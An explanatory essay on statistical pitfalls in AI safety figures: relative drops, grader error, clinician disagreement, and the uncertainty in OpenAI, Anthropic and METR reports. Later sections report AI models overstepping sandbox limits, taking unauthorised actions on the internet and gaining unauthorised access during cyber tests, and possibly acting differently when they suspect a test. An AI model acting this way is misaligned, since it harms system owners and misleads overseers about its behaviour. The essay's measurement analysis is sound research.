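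By April 2026, Anthropic had replaced the multiple in this trial with an absolute benchmark. It would consider the result for Claude Mythos Preview notable if assisted participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and they averaged 4.3. An absolute count has no cap and does not depend on the control group, which had only six members this time. But developers can still change the benchmark, and Mythos Preview would have met the earlier one of 4.5. Anthropic had said in the Opus 4.5 card that it might revise the earlier threshold, which it considered highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

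The biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports expert ratings of uplift rather than a multiple. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and the biology experts' median was 2. Such ratings avoid an unstable denominator, but experts must imagine how they would have done without the model. People may judge this poorly. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

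Multiples are still used outside biology. One reason the September 2026 card gives for considering a risk threshold uncrossed is that Anthropic's own AI progress has not accelerated twofold in a sustained way. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had asked 18 employees how much the model raised their productivity, and one condition for ruling out a similar threshold was a median estimate below 3 times. The median was 2 times, but the mean was 3.2 times.

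## The 65 to 80 per cent drop in unsatisfactory ChatGPT replies to people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut unsatisfactory replies to people in mental distress by 65 to 80 per cent. Clinicians who judged difficult conversations found a drop of 39 to 52 per cent, and OpenAI's automated tests imply a drop of 61 to 95 per cent. These figures can all be correct because they come from different conversations, graders and baseline models.

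### Three measurements of one update

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies in each area, then used them to train the model and track its performance.

| | Production traffic | Clinicians' judgements | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
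| Conversations | Recent ChatGPT use | Challenging cases | More than 1,000 challenging cases per area |
| Grader | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Grader models |
| Baseline | GPT-5, 15 August version | GPT-4o, an older model | GPT-5, 15 August version |
| Drop, psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 90% (score rose from 27% to 92%) |
| Drop, self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 61% (77% to 91%) |
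| Drop, emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 95% (50% to 97%) |

OpenAI published only the scores for the automated tests, not the drops. The drops in the table compare the shares of replies that failed, using the more exact scores from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) where they are available. The addendum describes a passing reply as one without disallowed content, which is a lower bar than the announcement's description of a reply that complies with the desired behaviour.

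Only the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August version of GPT-5, the drop they found would be smaller for that reason alone, but OpenAI gives no GPT-4o score on the automated tests to check this. The production figure for self-harm also includes the effect of additional safeguards, so the new model may not account for all of it.

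The clinicians' figures are less precise than they look. The three counts add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's total of "more than 1,800" replies, so each count probably includes replies from both models. The uncertainty in the 39 per cent drop for psychosis and mania also depends on GPT-4o's rate of unsatisfactory replies, which OpenAI did not publish. If the 677 replies in that category were split evenly between the models and GPT-4o's rate was 40 per cent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about a 24 per cent drop to a 52 per cent drop. If the rate was only 10 per cent, the interval would run from a small rise to a 63 per cent drop.

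### How the mix of conversations changes the drop

An overall drop is a weighted average of the drops in different kinds of conversation. Each kind is weighted by its share of the bad replies before the change, not its share of the conversations. Hard conversations can therefore dominate the result even when they are rare.

In a hypothetical example, the old model replies badly in 40 per cent of hard conversations and 2 per cent of ordinary ones. An update halves the rate in hard conversations, to 20 per cent, and cuts it by 90 per cent in ordinary ones, to 0.2 per cent. In the table, only the mix of hard and ordinary conversations varies.

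| Share of hard conversations | Bad replies before | Bad replies after | Overall relative drop | Absolute drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 83% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 69% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 57% | 5.4 |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 20 |

As the share of hard conversations rises, the update produces a smaller relative drop in unsatisfactory replies but a larger absolute one. If the relative drop were the same for hard conversations as for the rest, the mix would not affect the overall relative drop, however much the baseline rates differed.

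This could explain why clinicians found smaller drops on challenging cases than OpenAI found in production. The 30-fold and twofold reductions after anti-scheming training show a similar contrast. But this explanation doesn't fit the automated tests, which also used challenging cases but produced the largest drops in two of the three areas.

A change in the mix of conversations can lower the rate of bad replies even when the model stays the same. If the share of hard conversations in the example fell from 5 to 2 per cent, the old model's rate would fall from 3.9 to 2.8 per cent, a relative drop of 29 per cent. OpenAI had also started rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which could have changed the mix.

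Testing both models on the same conversations prevents this. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and estimated how often the new replies would break each policy. The estimate for harassment was 0.056 per cent of turns. OpenAI warns that such estimates can be substantially biased, because when the earlier model rewrote its own replies, the rates differed from those for the originals.

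### From a percentage to a number of people

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculates that 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users, a total Raicu attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. On the same total, each 0.15 per cent group would be 1.2 million people. Some users appear in more than one group, so adding the three figures would count them more than once.

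To estimate how many people with signs of suicidal planning benefited from the update, one has to make several assumptions:

1. ChatGPT has exactly 800 million weekly users.
2. The estimate of 0.15 per cent is accurate, which gives 1.2 million people.
3. Before the update, 10 per cent of these people received at least one unsatisfactory reply in a week. This figure is invented, because OpenAI did not publish the baseline rate.
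4. The 65 per cent drop, which OpenAI measured across replies, applies equally to people.

The number of people receiving an unsatisfactory reply would then fall from 120,000 to 42,000 a week, a reduction of 78,000. If the third assumption were 1 per cent instead of 10, the reduction would be 7,800, which is also consistent with the published percentages.

The fourth assumption also matters. Suppose 10 per cent of replies were unsatisfactory before the update and 3.5 per cent after it, and each person received 20 relevant replies that failed independently. The share of people who received at least one unsatisfactory reply would fall from 88 to 51 per cent, a drop of 42 per cent rather than 65. The same ceiling effect shrinks relative drops when an attacker can try many times.

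Errors in detecting distress affect the second assumption. OpenAI says its detection system has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of all users for psychosis or mania, and missed nobody, the true prevalence would be about 0.02 per cent instead of 0.07. Missed cases would bias the estimate downward. An unsatisfactory reply also doesn't necessarily cause harm, so these numbers don't measure how many people were harmed.

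### What grader error does to the drop

A grader's sensitivity is the share of bad replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of good replies it passes. Suppose the true rate of bad replies falls from 1.0 to 0.2 per cent, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent.

- Before the change, it flags 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 1.395 per cent of replies.
- After the change, it flags 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.998 = 0.679 per cent.

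The observed drop is 51 per cent, but the true drop is 80 per cent. The grader misses the same share of bad replies before and after the change, so the whole error comes from false alarms. After the change, false alarms outnumber the real failures that the grader catches by almost three to one.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978. For the rate of bad replies, it is

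corrected rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. If the grader is equally accurate on both versions, the divisor cancels out of the ratio. The corrected rate ratio is then (0.679 − 0.5)/(1.395 − 0.5) = 0.2, which recovers the true drop of 80 per cent.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the grader's accuracy by comparing its labels with human ones. Lee and colleagues include this source of error in the interval. Let p be the observed rate among n graded replies and θ the corrected rate. Humans have labelled m₀ good replies and m₁ bad ones, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and J is Se + Sp − 1. Then

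squared standard error of θ ≈ [ p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1−Se)/m₁ ] / J²

With 10,000 graded replies from the new version, 2,000 human-labelled good replies and 200 bad ones, the corrected rate is 0.2 per cent plus or minus 0.39 points. Ignoring the uncertainty about the grader would shrink the margin to 0.18 points. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the middle term, so when failures are rare, adding human labels on good replies narrows the margin most.

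The uncertainty about the relative drop is also large. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 of the 2,000 good replies, the 95 per cent interval for its false-alarm rate would be 0.24 to 0.92 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.24 per cent, the corrected drop is 62 per cent. Above 0.68 per cent, the corrected new rate of unsatisfactory replies is below zero, so the data are consistent with a drop of 100 per cent. Grading more replies would not narrow this range, but testing the grader on more human-labelled good replies would. With 20,000 of them and 100 false alarms, the corrected drop would be between about 72 and 91 per cent.

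The cancellation fails if the grader's error rates differ between the two versions. In the example, suppose it wrongly flags 0.7 per cent of the new version's good replies but only 0.5 per cent of the old version's. An evaluator who applied the old false-alarm rate to both would report a drop of 58 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind when two models answered the same biology questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one grader scored 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. In the more severe of the paper's two case studies, applying the same correction to both models made the better one look clearly worse. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the grader against human labels for each model separately.

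Graders in this field make far more errors than the one in the example. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and four grader models rate 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. The grader models caught 77 to 85 per cent of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated potentially very harmful. One of them, GPT-4o, also gave that rating in about 6 per cent of comparisons where an individual clinician had rated the chatbot's behaviour safe or suboptimal.

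A grader with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent and a sensitivity of 80 per cent would show a true fall in bad replies from 1.0 to 0.2 per cent as a drop of only 9 per cent. OpenAI observed drops of 65 to 80 per cent in production. Either its grader had a much lower false-alarm rate, or bad replies were much more common than 1 per cent in the conversations it graded. If false alarms were equally common on both versions, OpenAI's production figures would understate the true drops.

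### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of replies, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How good this is depends on how common undesirable replies were. Two clinicians who each called half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. If each called 20 per cent undesirable at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time, close to the bottom of OpenAI's range.

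Disagreement among clinicians can make a real drop look smaller. If each clinician independently misjudged 15 per cent of good replies and 15 per cent of bad ones, any two would agree 74.5 per cent of the time. A true fall in bad replies from 30 to 15 per cent would then appear as a fall from 36 to 25.5 per cent. The measured drop would be 29 per cent instead of 50, so this error alone could account for much of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the production figures.

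That calculation assumes that a correct answer exists, which Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) question in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between replies, was only 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another put keeping the user engaged first, and the third gave weight to culture. An average drop could therefore combine a large improvement by one clinician's standards with almost none by another's.

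Bentley and colleagues found much better agreement, with a chance-corrected score of 0.77. Their clinicians worked for one company, trained together and answered 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. A detailed checklist probably makes ratings more consistent, but partly by fixing in advance which clinical approach counts as correct.

### Tests built from earlier failures

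Another problem is that OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Scores on such cases tend to improve on a second test even if nothing has changed, a pattern called regression to the mean.

Suppose a model fails 80 per cent of the time on 1,000 hard conversations and 10 per cent of the time on 9,000 easy ones. One run produces about 800 hard failures and 900 easy ones, and the developer turns these 1,700 conversations into a test. When the same model takes the test, it fails about 640 of the hard cases and 90 of the easy ones, or 43 per cent of the total. Because it failed every one of these cases in the first run, its failure rate has dropped by 57 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed.

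OpenAI avoided this simple form of the error by running the August version on the finished tests. That version scored 27 per cent on mental health, whereas it would have started at zero on a test made only of its own recorded failures. But rerunning the old model doesn't remove the advantage that such a test gives to a model with different weaknesses. Suppose an old model always fails on one tenth of conversations and a new model always fails on an unrelated tenth. The two are equally good overall, but on a test built from the old model's failures, the new model would appear to have 90 per cent fewer failures.

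OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about jailbreaks, attributing the lower scores of two earlier models to prompts that attacker models had designed to beat earlier models. The production figures from October 2025 are less affected by this problem because nobody selected the traffic for the old model's failures. Despite the missing baseline rates, they are better evidence of the average effect on users than the 90 and 95 per cent drops.

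Tests built from failures can also change. Sixteen days after the October announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same August and October versions.

| Test | Failures, October publication | Relative drop | Failures, November publication | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4% | 90% | 74.9% to 5.6% | 93% |
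| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4% | 95% | 31.2% to 1.4% | 96% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% to 11.0% | 44% | 14.2% to 5.7% | 60% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% to 6.7% | 47% | 10.7% to 10.7% | 0% |

The baseline for emotional reliance fell by 18 points, yet the relative drop barely changed. On self-harm intent, the improvement disappeared. The October scores for the two self-harm tests are also inconsistent with the announcement's rise from 77 to 91 per cent. The August version scored 87 per cent on one test and 81 per cent on the other, and no weighted average of those scores can be as low as 77. The announcement must have used another test or another scoring rule.

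### Later figures and outside criticism

The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost some of the gains on the difficult tests. Its failure rate rose from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent on mental health and from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent on emotional reliance. OpenAI calls both changes slight regressions, although the rate doubled on mental health and nearly quadrupled on emotional reliance. Early measurements on live traffic suggested slightly better results on mental health and worse results on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

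Such measurements have wide error bars because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial with a million messages for each version would include only about 100 such messages per version. If bad replies fell from five to two, the drop would be 60 per cent, but the confidence interval would run from a 92 per cent drop to a doubling.

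By May 2026, OpenAI was testing its models with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a 3.7 per cent failure rate on emotional reliance, compared with 0.5 per cent for the previous Instant model. This sevenfold increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments, and planned to investigate why the two kinds of test differed.

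The same month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced another set of relative improvements, again without baselines or intervals. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50 per cent. Because this figure measures the gain in safe replies, the corresponding drop in unsafe ones depends on the starting rate. A rise in safe replies from 60 to 90 per cent would cut unsafe replies by 75 per cent, while a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would cut them by 12.5 per cent. If the 50 per cent is a relative gain, the earlier model replied safely in at most two-thirds of these test conversations, since the new rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

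Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI's October report did not describe in detail how the company identified problematic conversations, or commit it to regular updates. It also questioned how independent the clinicians were. OpenAI had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, and the changed November scores support that warning.

Outside tests in 2026 looked at the whole product, not only individual replies. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas in October. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a breakdown in the system that should notify parents when a teenager is at risk. Measuring the drop in bad replies, however accurately, would not reveal that kind of failure.

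## How frontier developers and evaluators report uncertainty

OpenAI announced its distress figures without baseline rates or intervals, so outsiders could not work out how precise they were. To judge a headline safety number, a reader needs the counts behind it, an interval with its type and confidence level, and the name of the comparator. It also helps to know whether the testers compared the models prompt by prompt and whether they reran the test. Anthropic and METR published several summaries of new models between June and November 2026. Most results in them name a comparator, but few include enough information to calculate an interval.

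### What readers get from a summary

Anthropic's system cards open with an executive summary, and many readers will read no further. In the summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model's accuracy on factual questions as slightly below that of Mythos 5, "within error bars". In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the election-integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but "within the margin of error". Anthropic doesn't give the interval alongside either statement.

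METR mostly expresses its uncertainty in words. In its June summary on Mythos 5, METR (2026) reports that the model generally outperformed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. In its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

Some passages in the cards are more exact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two scientific exercises in the Mythos 5.2 card. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model.

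| Result | Numbers given | Comparator | Can a reader calculate an interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, factual accuracy | None | Mythos 5 | No |
| Mythos 5.1, working around safeguards in internal use | Under 0.01% of monitored completions | None | No |
| Opus 5.5, election integrity | None | Opus 5 | No |
| Mythos 5.2, task impossible without the model | 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 | None | Yes: 57% to 93% and 64% to 97% |
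| METR's tests of Mythos 5 | 38 tasks, no scores | Early Mythos Preview | No |
| METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 | None | Fable 5.1 | No |

The raw counts are the most useful entries because anyone can compute a Wilson interval from them. These intervals are too narrow if participants worked in teams and influenced one another's opinions. They also describe what participants believed they could have done without the model, which nobody tested.

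Anthropic reports that graders in the same exercises estimated how long it would take to reproduce the submissions without the model, at 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The ratio is 1.8, but a reader would need the spread of the graders' estimates to know whether it differs reliably from 1.

Both models attempted METR's 38 tasks, so a paired comparison would be possible. Suppose Mythos 5 solved eight tasks that the earlier model failed, and failed two that the earlier model solved. McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.11. With a split of nine to one, p would be 0.02. The phrase "generally outperformed" could describe either result. METR's judgement on Mythos 5.2 rests mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information that Anthropic supplied. Rerunning that task would show how consistently the model performs on it, but not how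 the model compares with Fable 5.1 on other tasks.

A small percentage without a denominator can also hide a large count. If Anthropic monitored ten million completions of Mythos 5.1, 0.01 per cent would be 1,000 completions.

The Mythos 5.1 summary also reports some results well. Anthropic describes the model's overall misaligned behaviour as slightly worse than Opus 5's but better than that of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, so readers can see that the direction of the change depends on which model is used for comparison. Anthropic also labels one result on simulated influence campaigns "inconclusive", because the test used simulated people and appears to have reached its ceiling.

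### The Mythos 5.2 sandbox result

The choice of comparator matters even more for one of the main safety results on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 was tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 overstepped those limits in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

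Compared with Mythos 5, the relative drop is 92 per cent (a 12.6-fold reduction) and the absolute drop is 35.9 percentage points. Compared with Opus 5.5, the relative drop is 6 per cent and the absolute drop is 0.2 percentage points. Rounding alone means the 6 per cent figure could be anywhere between 3 and 9 per cent.

Both comparisons are legitimate. The 92 per cent figure measures progress within the Mythos line since Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. But Opus 5.5, whose card dates from September, already had a rate close to 3 per cent, so readers can learn little from the figure about how Mythos 5.2 differs from the best-behaved model Anthropic already had.

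The precision of both figures depends on the number of scenarios. If all three models faced the same scenarios once each, the percentages imply a minimum for that number. The rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent must differ by at least one failure. Before rounding, they can differ by at most 0.3 points, so one scenario can be no more than 0.3 per cent of the total, and there must be at least 334 scenarios. Checking the possible counts one by one raises the minimum to 359, with 11 failures for Mythos 5.2 and 12 for Opus 5.5.

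That minimum doesn't apply if the models faced different numbers of scenarios, because one failure in 32 also rounds to 3.1 per cent, and one in 30 to 3.3 per cent. The table gives log-scale intervals for four hypothetical test sizes.

| Failures for Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5 (hypothetical) | 95% interval, compared with Mythos 5 | 95% interval, compared with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32, 1 of 30, 12 of 31 | 42% to 99% drop | 94% drop to 14 times the rate |
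| 11, 12 and 140 of 360 | 86% to 96% drop | 59% drop to 105% rise |
| 31, 33 and 390 of 1,000 | 89% to 94% drop | 42% drop to 52% rise |
| 310, 330 and 3,900 of 10,000 | 91% to 93% drop | 19% drop to 9% rise |

Every row shows a clear improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but none shows a clear difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Detecting a true fall from 3.3 to 3.1 per cent with 80 per cent probability would take about 120,000 scenarios per model, though pairing could greatly reduce that number. With 360 scenarios, if both models failed on the same 10, the paired interval would run from a 32 per cent drop to a 23 per cent rise. That is about a third as wide as the unpaired interval, but it would still be consistent with no change. The fair summary is that Mythos 5.2 behaved about as well as Opus 5.5 on this test, within a margin that depends on the counts.

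### Nine runs out of 43

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, the model with the 39 per cent rate, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and ran it without its cyber safeguards. The model reportedly acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 runs.

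The observed rate across the 43 runs is 21 per cent, with a Wilson interval of 11 to 35 per cent for the true rate under these conditions. This interval assumes that the runs were independent. If they were repeats of only five tasks, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be about 3.3. The runs would then give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 7 to 48 per cent.

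Nine unauthorised runs are enough to show that the model sometimes acts without authorisation, but a count this small is a poor baseline for measuring a fix. If a successor acted without authorisation in 3 of 43 runs, the relative drop would be 67 per cent, with an interval from a 90 per cent drop to a 15 per cent rise. If it did so in none, the exact method for two counts would show only that the rate had fallen by at least about half.

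This test and Anthropic's sandbox test differ in their tasks, what the model could reach and what counted as a failure, so the gap between their results (21 per cent here, 39 per cent in the sandbox) does not mean that Mythos 5 behaves better with real internet access.

### Error bars without labels

When developers do show uncertainty on a chart, readers often cannot tell what the error bars mean. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that most error bars developers had recently published showed one standard error on each side of the result. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68 per cent of the time, but people tend to read it as near certainty. A 95 per cent interval is roughly twice as wide.

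Error bars mislead most when a reader checks whether they overlap. If two models' results have the same standard error, s, and the tests are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, or about 1.41s.

- If bars of one standard error just touch, the results differ by 2s, which is 1.41 standard errors of the difference. The p-value is 0.16.
- If 95 per cent intervals just touch, the results differ by 3.92s, which is 2.77 standard errors of the difference. The p-value is 0.006.

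A gap between standard-error bars can be due to chance, while two 95 per cent intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Arawjo thinks missing a real difference in this second way is tolerable because benchmarks are noisy in ways that the intervals do not cover. That is reasonable when someone is announcing an improvement, but less reasonable when they are checking for harm, because overlapping intervals could be mistaken for evidence that a new model is no worse. An interval for the difference or the ratio itself avoids both problems.

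Arawjo's examples come from several organisations. Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy plus or minus a standard error. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, printed a "±" that its full leaderboard labels only as a "range". Epoch AI, a research group, labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. Arawjo found only one report that used 95 per cent intervals as error bars, METR's page on time horizons, and those bars were too faint to see easily.

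Anthropic labelled some recent benchmark charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that readers cannot tell from this whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what confidence level. The label may also mean that the analyst resampled only the attempts at each problem and kept the set of problems fixed. In that case, the bars reflect the model's randomness but not the choice of problems, and they could be very narrow on a test with few problems and many attempts.

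These charts are still better than the usual practice in research, where most benchmark papers include no statistical tests at all.

Even a properly labelled error bar can mislead readers if it has a hard edge. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which people treated values just inside the edge as possible and values just outside it as ruled out. People drew more accurate conclusions when the colour faded, so Arawjo suggests a solid band for the 95 per cent interval that fades through the 99 and 99.9 per cent intervals. This would suit fold reductions, whose upper limits are often too uncertain for a sharp edge to make much sense.

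### How METR calculates its intervals

METR's intervals describe a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes skilled people. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the model would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

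Many of METR's tasks resemble one another, so METR groups similar tasks into families and uses a hierarchical bootstrap. In each repetition, it draws families with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then the model's attempts at each drawn task, and refits the curve.

This captures more uncertainty than resampling within problems, because the families and tasks also vary between repetitions. It estimates how much the horizon might have changed with a different selection of similar tasks.

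Resampling does not account for errors in the human times. If METR's human testers took twice as long on every task as people familiar with the work would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The ratio of two models' horizons would still be correct, because the error doubles both and cancels. The error would not cancel if the times were wrong only for long tasks. Newer models' horizons depend most on those tasks, so the error would distort the apparent rate of progress.

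The curve also becomes less reliable once a model can do nearly all the tasks. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. With β equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 67 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon 80 per cent. If the two models attempted separate tasks, telling them apart reliably would take about 170 eight-hour tasks per model. With fewer tasks, the upper end of the interval for the horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, much as the upper limit of a fold reduction depends on the prior when the count is zero.

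METR hit this ceiling with Mythos 5. METR's 38 tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it concluded that it would need harder ones. METR still saw weaknesses that a success rate might not capture. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success.

METR has also estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which Mowshowitz reports as about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic again relied partly on the lack of a sustained twofold acceleration, but an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 cannot show that the acceleration is below 2. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the corresponding risk threshold. The denominator is also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would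 have progressed without AI.

### Guidance on reporting

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on how to design, run and report safety tests. It acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as one that measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. A relative drop in the failure rate measures only how often the model fails, because it weights every failure equally. If the remaining failures of Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox test were on average ten times as serious as those of Mythos 5, total severity would have fallen by only about 20 per cent, even though the failure rate fell by 92 per cent. If the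 remaining failures were less serious than those of Mythos 5, the 92 per cent would understate the improvement. Publishing a rate for each level of severity would show which is true, though the counts at the most serious level would often be too small for a useful ratio.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, asks researchers to state exactly what passes or fails and to count both harmful answers and needless refusals. Anthropic's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 cover both kinds of failure. For example, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent models.

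An ordinary error bar also doesn't show whether a result applies only to the questions used or to all questions like them, a distinction Keller and colleagues draw in their NIST report. METR's bootstrap is designed to support claims about all similar questions, while error bars from resampling within problems support claims only about the questions used. The phrase "within error bars" doesn't specify which interval is meant, and a difference can easily lie outside the interval for the questions used but inside the wider one for all similar questions.

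Batalis gives an example in which the measured task differs from the one that matters. A model that finds errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. Testing more planted errors would narrow the interval around the model's score, but it would not show whether the model could help with a failed experiment.

### Uncertainty outside the interval

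A model's awareness of being tested is another source of error that more samples cannot reduce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for this awareness with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. An investigator reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made.

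Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because the score itself implies that awareness affected what the model did.

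A rough calculation shows that test awareness could reverse the sandbox comparison between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Suppose each model suspected a test as often in the sandbox as in the audit, and never overstepped the limits when it did. All the failures would then come from scenarios where the model didn't suspect a test. The failure rate in those scenarios would be 3.1/0.57 = 5.4 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3/0.64 = 5.2 per cent for Opus 5.5, so the 6 per cent drop would become a 5 per cent rise. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 would still be 86 per cent, instead of 92, even if Mythos 5 never suspected a test.

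In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 would have overstepped the limits in every scenario where it suspected a test, and its true rate would be about 46 per cent, higher than that of Mythos 5. This is unlikely, but no sampling interval rules it out. Editing the model's reasoning, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with o3, would give better evidence.

Searches for failures can also miss some of them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic later explained that the scan had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

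Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.2. The interval accounts for chance variation in the number of incidents, but not for transcripts that nobody searched. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, also wrote to Anthropic to ask which models, period and types of test the 141,006 runs in the denominator covered. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the rate applies to current models or mixes several generations with very different rates.

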